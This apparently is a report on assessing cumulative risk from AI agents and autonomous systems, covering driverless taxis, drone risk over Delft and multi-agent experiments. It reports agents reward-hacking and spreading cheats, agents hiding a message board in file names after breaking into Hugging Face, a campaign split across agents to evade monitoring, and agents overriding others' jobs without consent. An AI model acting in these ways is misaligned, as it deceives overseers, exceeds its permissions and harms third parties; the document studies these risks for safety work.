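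A quota limits the load directly. To keep the average at or below 6 minutes, the line can accept ten extra calls an hour, or one from each operator. Somebody would have to enforce the quota and divide it among the operators, which raises the same difficulties as an annual limit on the risk from falling satellites. A fixed quota is also wasteful, because it blocks calls at three in the morning when the line is quiet, and treats an agent that phones for a deaf user the same as one that phones for the third time about the same question.

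Charges would make operators consider the delay they cause to others. When the line receives 80 calls an hour, one more call an hour adds about 9.5 seconds to the average call, or nearly 13 minutes in total for the other 80 callers. At 95 calls an hour, one more adds 3 minutes to the average, or nearly five hours in total. A flat fee would therefore be far too low when the line was busy, and a charge that rose with the load would work better.

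The city could also use the money to hire more handlers. Capacity for 115 calls an hour would bring the average back to 3 minutes even with all ten operators' agents calling. If the city spent the money on something else, a rich operator could keep paying while residents kept waiting. Charges are also unsuitable for an emergency line, and a quota is better, because a delay there can kill and an operator should not be able to buy permission to cause one.

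The service could instead carry out the assessment itself. It sees the whole load without anybody's cooperation, and it knows how many staff it has and which delays are dangerous. It can also change how it answers. If the advice line took residents' calls before agents' calls, without interrupting a call in progress, residents' calls would take about 3.5 minutes on average and agents' calls nearly an hour, by the standard formula for such a queue. The line would need to make exceptions for people who use an agent because they cannot use a phone, and it would need agents to identify themselves truthfully.

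The main objection to leaving the assessment to the service is that the party suffering the harm has to do the work. A national ambulance service may employ analysts who can do it, but the moderator of a small wiki has only an evening to spare. Operators should therefore pay for the assessment, or at least supply the figures in a form a volunteer can use.

The most practical arrangement is for the service to set the threshold and publish its current waiting times, while operators label their agents' calls and report the totals. A regulator could then impose quotas or charges if the threshold was likely to be crossed. Most of this needs cooperation that a single developer cannot arrange, but a developer can act on published waiting times without any data from its competitors. It could make its agents postpone every non-urgent call while the average wait was above a published level. Computers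 on the internet have similarly slowed the data they send when they detect congestion since the late 1980s.

The developer can test this rule before release and include it in the safety case, along with the assumed number of other operators. But the rule is weak if competitors ignore it. If five of the ten operators stopped calling, the average wait would fall from 12 minutes to 4.8, and the other five could respond to the shorter queue by making more calls. The companies that stopped would then have fewer satisfied customers, and residents might wait as long as before.

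## Checking the method against driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide a real test of the method, unlike the ten invented operators on the advice line. They share streets with millions of people who have never hired one, and fire departments, police, schools and regulators have kept an unusually full public record of the trouble they cause. The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company and runs in 15 cities. Its main rival until late 2023 was Cruise, owned by General Motors.

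### How UL 4600 treats other road users

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles that requires a safety case. It defines a loss as any substantial bad outcome, from damaged property to the death of an animal or a person, so a pedestrian's injury counts just as a passenger's does. ISO 26262, the older standard for all road vehicles, covers only physical injury to people, and only when a malfunction causes it.

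Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that even UL 4600, whose main author was Koopman, is too narrow. One of their examples is a taxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely. Stopping makes a crash less likely, so the taxi is working as designed. If it stops in front of a fire engine, an engineer who follows ISO 26262 has no malfunction to examine. Under UL 4600, a death in the fire would count as a loss, but the delay alone probably would not. UL 4600 also leaves the developer to define "safe".

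Koopman and Widen would extend "loss" to include harm a vehicle causes to the society around it, and "risk" to include patterns of losses, such as injuries concentrated among vulnerable people. The safety case would then have to show that the vehicle meets a set of constraints. One constraint could be a lower crash rate than that of human drivers, but meeting it would not make up for violating another.

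A hypothetical technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths illustrates the problem. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but 40 of those would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Judged by the average, the technology would be a great success, even though people outside the cars would face twice the risk.

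The proposal does not settle who chooses the constraints. Every group with a stake in the roads could ask for one, and a long enough list could keep a car that saves lives off the road. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce the net benefit. They would use them anyway, partly because a car company cannot analyse every way its vehicles might disrupt a city. But it can have them follow simple rules that an engineer can test, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or avoiding a street where another driverless taxi is already stuck.

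### Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo has published most of the evidence on crashes. Its latest comparison, from 24 September 2026, covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

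| Study | Driverless miles | Baseline | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, journal paper | 56.7 million | Human crash rates | 92% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 270 million | Human crash rates in the same cities | 93% fewer injury crashes | 86% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | No separate figure | No separate figure |

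The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the first of these, which Waymo summarised on its blog. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

On these figures, Waymo has not shifted crash risk onto pedestrians. Pedestrians benefited more than road users did on average, which is the opposite of what happens in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical city.

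Critics have pointed out that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports the company's reply that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that an empty car can still hurt people outside it. That is a good answer as far as third parties are concerned, because having no passengers doesn't make a car safer for pedestrians. A more serious limitation is that Waymo's safety hub, which had data up to March 2026, took its baseline from human crash rates on surface streets, so its comparison can't be used to judge the company's record on freeways.

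None of these studies can show much about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, including fewer than one pedestrian death. Even if no one had died in a crash with a Waymo, the company could be 95% confident only that its true rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely better than the national average. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries "or worse", but most of the people hurt in those crashes survived.

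### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her too. After stopping, it lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event. They respond that a car that has hit someone should not move until it has located that person.

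California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension covered both deployment and testing without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

This accident appears in the crash statistics as one pedestrian injury. The other driver caused the first collision, and a careful human might also have failed to brake in time. But few humans would then have driven on with the pedestrian under the car. A rate per million miles does not distinguish the collision from the dragging, although the dragging revealed a flaw that Cruise's other cars could share.

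### Fire engines, police and school buses

By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these cases definitively harmed anyone. Eleven of the 74 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency crews in the country. Its residents face a disproportionate share of the delays, so a limit on individual risk would need to start with their risk rather than the average San Franciscan's.

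Similar cases have continued elsewhere. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site citing TechCrunch, a Waymo got stuck during a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025 because it could not reverse along the freeway as police directed. One of Waymo's remote staff called 911, and an officer spent about half an hour moving the car. The site also reports a delay to an ambulance crew in Austin, where officials said no patients were harmed.

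In March 2026, leaders of emergency services complained to federal regulators about driverless taxis at a private meeting. WIRED obtained a recording and reported in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* that one fire official called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims". In July, the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to every developer of driverless cars. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares or traffic cones. He rejected the excuse that emergencies are rare "edge cases".

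Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show how a software flaw spreads. American drivers must stop for a bus with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo traced the problem to software released on 20 August. The Austin school district counted at least 19 illegal passes that term, none of which injured anyone (Good Morning America). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company recalled the software in December.

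Waymo said it had finished installing the correction by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo also paused freeway trips in other states. It then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and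 one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole fleet.

It is hard to tell from these counts whether driverless cars obstruct emergency services more often than human drivers do. Human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, but none of the counts comes with a per-mile rate for them. The federal order requiring companies to report crashes does not provide the missing comparison, because a car can block a fire engine without crashing.

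### When the whole fleet stops

In 2023, a line of Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. The explanation at the time was that a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake or a power cut disabled communications or traffic lights.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late, which added to the congestion. The company said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day.

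Requests from Waymo's cars to remote staff form a queue like the advice line's. If the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300, the same formula gives an average response time of 12 seconds. At 590 requests an hour, the average rises to six minutes, and above 600 the queue keeps growing. An engineer who tested one car at one dead signal would see only the 12-second wait, so the safety case should include the number of remote staff. In a letter to NHTSA, US Senator Markey complains that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely (Markey, 2026).

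A power cut is also a common cause that can stop the taxis when a city most needs its ambulances. If cars from several companies depend on the same mobile network, no company can tell from its own count of stalled cars how many streets all the stalled cars block together.

### What regulators now require

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case and a summary of every time a car became immobilised in the previous 12 months. The summary covers harm that crash reports omit. The safety case requirement gives companies latitude. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies may choose their own methods because no single overarching standard exists, and that they need only describe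 how their evidence supports the case rather than submit all of it.

The rules on emergencies, which took effect on 1 July, are more specific. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). These are constraints of the kind Koopman and Widen proposed, since a company with a good crash record must still answer on time.

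Texas has also introduced licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), and a San Francisco supervisor has proposed fines for obstructing emergency crews. Federal rules are further behind. In July, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance standards and was drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless cars since 2017 (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). The agency asked developers for solutions in its letter to them but set no numerical limit, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for something that can put a human driver in jail.

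### Applying the steps

Waymo's crash comparisons list the people a car might hit, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They leave out the patient waiting for an ambulance, the firefighter who has to move a car, and the child who steps off a bus just after a car has passed. Engineers would have found all three by tracing each of the car's actions to the people it affects, because the car stops in its lane every day and they only have to ask who is behind the car.

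| Event | Counts in the crash comparison | Counts as a loss under UL 4600 | Shows up in a test of one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car injures a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | No | No | Yes |
| A stopped car delays a fire engine | No | Probably only if the delay causes injury or damage | Yes, if the test includes an emergency |
| Many cars stall in a power cut | No | Probably only if the delay causes injury or damage | No |

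The delay passes the four-question test for including a harm, much as the delay to emergency calls did. The fire service can time it, and the company can reduce it with better software or more remote staff.

Waymo mainly assesses safety per mile. This suits a comparison with human drivers but, like a limit per rocket launch, doesn't show how total risk grows with the fleet. Regulators have instead treated the fleet as the unit. The freeway ban applied to every Waymo in California, not just the cars that had entered the closure, which was reasonable because all the cars run the same software.

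### Can fewer crashes make up for a delayed ambulance?

The argument for driverless taxis is strong on total harm. In March 2026, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or 46 a year. If one obstruction in 100 seriously harmed a patient, Waymo's cars would have to obstruct emergency crews 4,600 times a year to cancel that benefit, and the published counts are far lower. Banning the taxis over these delays would probably leave a city with more injured people, many of whom would need an ambulance.

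Many people receive both the benefit and the harm. Someone who walks to work in San Francisco is less likely to be hit by a car and may one day wait longer for a paramedic. This is closer to Hansson's fair exchange of risks than the personal agent case was, because residents who never take a taxi still benefit from safer streets. The exchange is much worse for a housebound heart patient, who rarely crosses a road and often needs an ambulance.

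But a company can use a benefit to offset a harm only if it cannot get the benefit without causing the harm. Driving past school buses does not help Waymo's cars avoid cyclists. The company could recognise closed lanes, answer emergency crews quickly and hire enough remote staff for a power cut while keeping its crash rate just as low. These precautions would cost money without making anyone less safe, so under ALARP the company would need a strong reason to refuse them. Its record with pedestrians is not such a reason, just as a clean record does not excuse a human driver who blocks a fire engine.

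The two harms do conflict when a car has to decide whether to move. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people but block more ambulances, while one that clears the lane more readily may do what the Cruise taxi did. The developer should weigh crashes against delays openly in the safety case, with an estimate of both and advice from the ambulance service on how quickly a delay becomes dangerous.

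A better crash rate is therefore a good reason to let the taxis keep running while the company corrects its faults, but the safety case should not treat it as offsetting the delays they cause. Those delays need their own fleet-wide limit and a stress scenario in which the power fails. The average record is least informative about that scenario, because millions of ordinary miles include very few citywide emergencies.

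## Testing whether the methods hold for agents in shared environments

A firefighter can see which driverless taxi is blocking the street and read its number plate. An AI agent that writes to an inbox or a code repository is harder to watch, and it works among agents that other companies built. Most of the methods in earlier sections come from chemical plants, dikes and rockets, and they rest on five assumptions that may not hold for such agents:

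1. Engineers can list the types of accident that matter.
2. Each type happens about as often next year as it did last year.
3. Engineers know who is exposed and how heavily.
4. Separate sources of risk fail independently.
5. Somebody can identify the operator behind the harm.

Few of the methods need all five.

| Method | List of accidents | Stable frequencies | Known exposure | Independence | Known operator |
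|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on individual risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| F-N curve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it adds up separate agents | No |
| Dividing a limit among deployments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a known correlation | Yes |
| Cumulative impact assessment | No | Partly | Yes | No | Only to reduce the load |
| Stress scenario | One accident | No | Yes | No | No |

### Drones over Delft

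Drones are the nearest precedent, because a delivery company may fly thousands of small aircraft over people who are not its customers. Jiang and colleagues compared European and American drone rules in 2020 and found that none of them accounted for the combined risk of many flights over the same population.

Blom, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Third party risk modelling of Unmanned Aircraft System operations*, filled this gap with three measures that airports already use. For individual risk, someone who stays at one spot survives the year only if every flight misses, so if flight 1 has a chance r₁ of killing them, flight 2 a chance r₂ and so on up to flight N:

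individual risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_N)

When the risks are small, this is almost equal to their sum. Collective risk (the expected deaths per year) and the F-N curve are also sums over all flights.

Blom and colleagues tried the measures on an imaginary parcel service in the Dutch city of Delft. It has one hub, 120,838 residents within 2.5 kilometres and 1,582,985 deliveries a year. Their simulation works like this:

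1. It draws delivery addresses in proportion to where people live, and picks the smaller of two drones that can carry the parcel.
2. It plans the flight out and back, and makes drones fail at random moments, about once in 2,900 flight hours.
3. It works out where each failed drone lands, allowing for wind, and how likely the impact is to kill somebody standing there.
4. To count deaths, it assumes that 10% of residents are outdoors and unprotected at any time.

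The average flight would cause about 0.7 deaths per million flight hours, below a proposed limit of one. Yet 81.5% of residents live where an unprotected person would face a yearly risk above one in a million, the Dutch limit. An added risk of less than one in a trillion per flight is enough to produce that result. The risk is highest at the hub, where every drone climbs and descends. Someone who stayed there all year would have about a 1 in 43 chance of being killed.

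Collective risk comes to 0.063 deaths a year, which Blom and colleagues put at 38 times the acceptable level. They derived that level by adding up the Dutch criterion line from one death upwards, but Dutch authorities normally apply the line only from ten deaths, and a falling drone almost never kills more than one person. The British line is a fairer test at one death, and the service exceeds it about sixfold. The failure rate comes from a study of how reliable a small drone over a city would need to be, so it doesn't describe how often real drones crash.

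Blom and Jiang (2021), in *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*, replaced the simulation with formulas. Drone researchers commonly propose that a drone should pose no more risk per flight hour to people on the ground than an airliner does. Blom and Jiang found that this rule keeps individual risk within the Dutch limit only while the average resident receives fewer than 0.8 deliveries a year. An estimate for Paris is about 13 deliveries per resident a year. The 0.8 threshold is the same for a suburb and a city centre, because drones must be more reliable in a denser area, but the residents there also order more parcels in total. Blom and Jiang number their 11 assumptions, such as an even spread of residents and straight flights at constant speed, so that a reviewer can challenge each one, and a safety case for agents should do the same.

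The method of adding up risks across flights also works for software agents. A person's risk then depends on how much they rely on a service that many agents contact, instead of how close they live to the hub, so a patient who often needs the emergency line corresponds to the person who lives beside the hub. The formula for individual risk assumes that flights fail independently, but even when failures are linked, the chance that at least one agent kills a particular person can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Expected deaths can also be added up whether or not failures are linked. Links do affect the F-N curve, because linked failures turn many small accidents into one large one.

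Other features do not carry over to agents. A broken drone falls close to where it failed, so assessors can use census data to estimate roughly who is underneath, whereas a faulty agent can reach anybody with an email address.

### Accidents that only happen in groups

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion happens when agents cooperate although they are supposed to compete or work separately. They point out that making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners want different things. They also complained that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. In August 2026, Will Anderson of the Cooperative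 AI Foundation still found hardly any tests of groups of agents in the documents that companies publish with their models (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

These categories help an engineer start a list of possible accidents, but they don't show which accidents to expect in a particular place. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, looked for accidents in 77 simulated scenarios with five models. In each, several users want something from a shared resource that cannot satisfy everybody. In one version, a single agent, the coordinator, serves all the users. In another, every user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the four settings.

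| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, against the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, against the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

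In the fourth setting, a group orders food or books a trip, and one member has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The clinic resembles the invented clinic in earlier sections. An agent can book an urgent patient only by moving somebody else's routine appointment, and the person who loses the slot is a third party to that agent. Many failures were not ones an engineer would have predicted. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a day after the deadline rather than displace anyone. In runs where agents could not send messages, many of the agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra gave five empty replies in a row, after which the test software retired them. That left 75 calls unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients. None of those 63 got an appointment in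 time.

A developer could find such failures by testing agents in groups, but the failures found would still be specific to the setting. For example, agents stalled over the computing budget but overrode one another's choices when ordering food. These results show that single-agent tests miss some failures. The percentages don't show how often real clinics would be harmed, because Paliskara and colleagues wrote the simulated scenarios with the help of language models and chose them to create competition.

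Exposure is just as hard to measure. The researchers in Delft knew how many parcels would fly over each street, but the owner of an agent that books clinic appointments cannot see other companies' agents, just as the operators on the advice line could not. The number of those agents helps determine who gets displaced. The clinic is better placed to measure exposure, which is a reason to prefer cumulative impact assessment.

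### How failure rates change in a group

The drone calculations multiply the number of flights by a failure rate that does not depend on how many drones are in the air. Agents' behavior, however, can change with how many agents there are. In the computing-budget experiment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Within a run, all agents used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. Both goals could not be met on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis,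 because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would cost about $1,445 a patient even if nobody else was treated. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

Teams of agents missed more patients with sepsis than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer could not have predicted either result from tests of one agent, or the sepsis result from the news task.

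Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only four points higher once the analysis controlled for these behaviours, so they account for 84% of the gap. Another AI model labelled the behaviours after being shown how each run had ended. It was told to quote evidence for every label, but hindsight could still have strengthened the link between the behaviours and the outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

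Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the project manager write down what safety required. That works inside one company, but agents from 20 companies that call the same emergency line have no shared project manager, and no company can appoint one for the others.

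A safety case should therefore state the group size that each failure rate applies to, just as a crash rate should be given for a type of road. Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for arguing that a system stays safe as it changes. Developers of agents should also apply it to changes in the system's surroundings, such as a rival's launch that doubles the number of agents on a service.

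### How cheating spreads between agents

Earlier sections dealt with failures that have a common cause, such as one faulty update or a model that many companies share. In those cases the flaw is there from the start, and the right test would reveal it in any single copy. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another after release, even if each passed its tests alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its answer was wrong, so correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's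 cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round, and 64 had orders to be honest. Among the remaining 191, those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. In networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the overall share of agents cheating reached 30% by the fourth round.

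Those figures show how an F-N curve can go wrong. If all 191 agents had acted independently at the 2% rate, about four would have cheated. The chance of 50 or more cheating would have been practically zero, so an engineer would have left an accident that large off the graph. In fact, about 57 cheated. If each cheat had been a wrong instruction to an ambulance service, the curve would have been accurate for small accidents and badly wrong for large ones.

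The estimate of expected harm would also be wrong, but for a different reason. Expected harm can be summed across agents even when their failures are linked, but the engineer would be using a 2% failure rate for each agent when the true average was 30%. The sum is correct only if the developer measures the failure rate while the agent is running alongside other agents, some of which are misbehaving.

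Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped: in the networks, 12% of agents cheated with a warning, compared with 30% without one. The warnings were less effective once an agent had accepted the cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when nobody had yet accepted it.

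There are good reasons not to assume that every bad habit will spread quickly among the world's agents. All the networks used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and when it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. The spread also required a cheat that solved the agents' own problem, so an agent that isn't looking for an ambulance would have no reason to copy a false emergency call.

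Agents can fail together without reading one another's work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with identical instructions each chose between two services, one able to finish six jobs and the other two. In some runs all nine picked the larger service, so three jobs failed while the smaller service sat idle. If each agent had picked the larger service at random 81% of the time, they would have finished 7.3 jobs on average. Similarly, a million copies of a personal agent would block a phone line if they all decided that nine in the morning was the best time to call, even with no faulty agents and no influence between them.

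The evidence from outside such experiments is thinner. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that fraudulent proofs spread among Google DeepMind's research agents through a shared library. Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used file names as a hidden message board, shared ways to break in, and cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

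Anderson concludes that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, others are likely to follow, and that safety cases underestimate this. For example, a case might argue that a model has no hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. Even if that is true, many copies could still misbehave together because of something they all read. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged them more than it corrupted them. Anderson also cites another study, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent.

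### Finding the operator

A limit works only if it is clear who must obey it. A chemical plant has an owner and a fence, but an agent's post on a public website may not reveal who runs the agent. Accounts are also a poor guide to which agent is acting. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, some copies of Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created.

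A person can also hide a harmful plan by dividing it up. Anderson recalls that in 2025 a hacking group had one set of Claude agents break an espionage campaign into tasks, then gave the tasks to other agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign at first because each task looked harmless. A safety case that examined one agent's actions at a time would have missed it too.

Even perfect records would not always settle who is to blame. Each of the ten operators on the medical advice line could show that its own agents added only seconds to the wait. Hammond and colleagues list diffuse accountability as an ethical problem of multi-agent systems and liability for harm as a governance problem. The methods that measure total harm to a person or service can still be used in such a case, but a limit divided among operators cannot be enforced when many operators each contribute a little.

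### Do numbers give false precision?

A critic could reasonably say that this makes risk figures for agents worse than useless, because a board or a regulator may remember a figure without remembering that it rests on guesses. An estimate of 0.00003 national outages a year, for example, looks like a measurement but would depend on guesses about faults, callers and rival products.

Drone regulators have acted on a similar worry. A method that European authorities use for medium-risk flights starts from equations for deaths and damage, but its guidance says that calculating the risk of such a flight would be unrealistic. Experts instead assign each operation to a qualitative risk class. Jiang and colleagues found no explanation of how the classes relate to the equations. A weakness of avoiding numbers is that risks can't be added up across flights, so marking each of 1.6 million flights "low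 risk" could not have revealed the problem in Delft.

The argument for using numbers is that they allow fair comparisons. If an engineer doesn't know how many callers die when the emergency line is busy, the estimated deaths for two designs may both be wrong by a factor of ten, but comparing them still shows which design is better. The drone result of 0.8 deliveries is similarly useful because it compares two rules without needing an estimate of how often drones crash.

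The defence fails when the error differs between the things compared. Testing one agent at a time might make a design with shared memory look better because it does the job faster, without showing that the memory lets a cheat spread between agents. Comparisons between models are no more reliable, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. The Anthropic agents in Vaid's study resisted cheating, but Vaid cites a different study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

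A developer can use a numerical estimate to rank two designs if both are tested in the same group and on the same task. The estimate can also show that a system is unacceptable if it exceeds the limit by more than the plausible error, but it cannot show that a system is acceptable when it is only slightly under the limit. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating more than twentyfold compared with a record of honest work, so an estimate from solo tests that is 60% of the limit does not show that an agent is acceptable in a shared environment.

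### Limiting actions instead of outcomes

Regulators could avoid much of the estimating by limiting what agents do. The European rules for low-risk drones that Jiang and colleagues reviewed cap weight at 25 kilograms and height at 120 metres, keep the aircraft within the pilot's sight, and keep heavier ones away from homes. The American rules also limited speed to 100 miles an hour and required registration. A police officer can check most of these without modelling how drones cause deaths. The equivalents for agents are caps on how often they act, permissions that block some actions, identification, and fast shutdown.

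Paliskara and colleagues provide the best evidence that such limits work. In the food and travel experiment, agents often placed the order before they had read a message with the special request. The researchers reran the failed attempts with different remedies:

| Remedy | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, same run again | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only one lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
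| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Restricting who could order had no effect, because the chosen agent still ordered too early. The block worked because it addressed that fault. Written rules were less effective than software. Rules against early orders and against overriding other people's choices improved the results, but the agents kept overriding choices. Vaid's agents likewise cheated despite an explicit rule. An action limit should therefore be enforced by software that the agent cannot get around by arguing, such as the program that lets only 20 agents an hour phone the emergency line.

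Action limits also have problems. One is that limiting each agent does not by itself limit the total. If each personal agent may contact the council once a week, a million agents could still send about 143,000 messages a day. Choosing a sensible cap requires knowing how many messages the council can handle before residents suffer, and that is a limit on an outcome.

A limit can also protect one group while leaving another worse off. In the computing-budget experiment, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a run. Runs with this interference usually finished work of greater total value. Banning it would protect the users whose jobs were affected but probably lower that total. The ban is still the better rule for third parties, because they never agreed to lose their work for the sake of someone else's.

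Limits on communication are harder to judge, because no general rule about whether agents may talk would suit both the clinic and the computing budget. At the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another, with 81% success against 69.5% in comparable runs, because the shared patient notes were enough. With the computing budget, the same restriction cut their performance from 30% of the best result to 7%.

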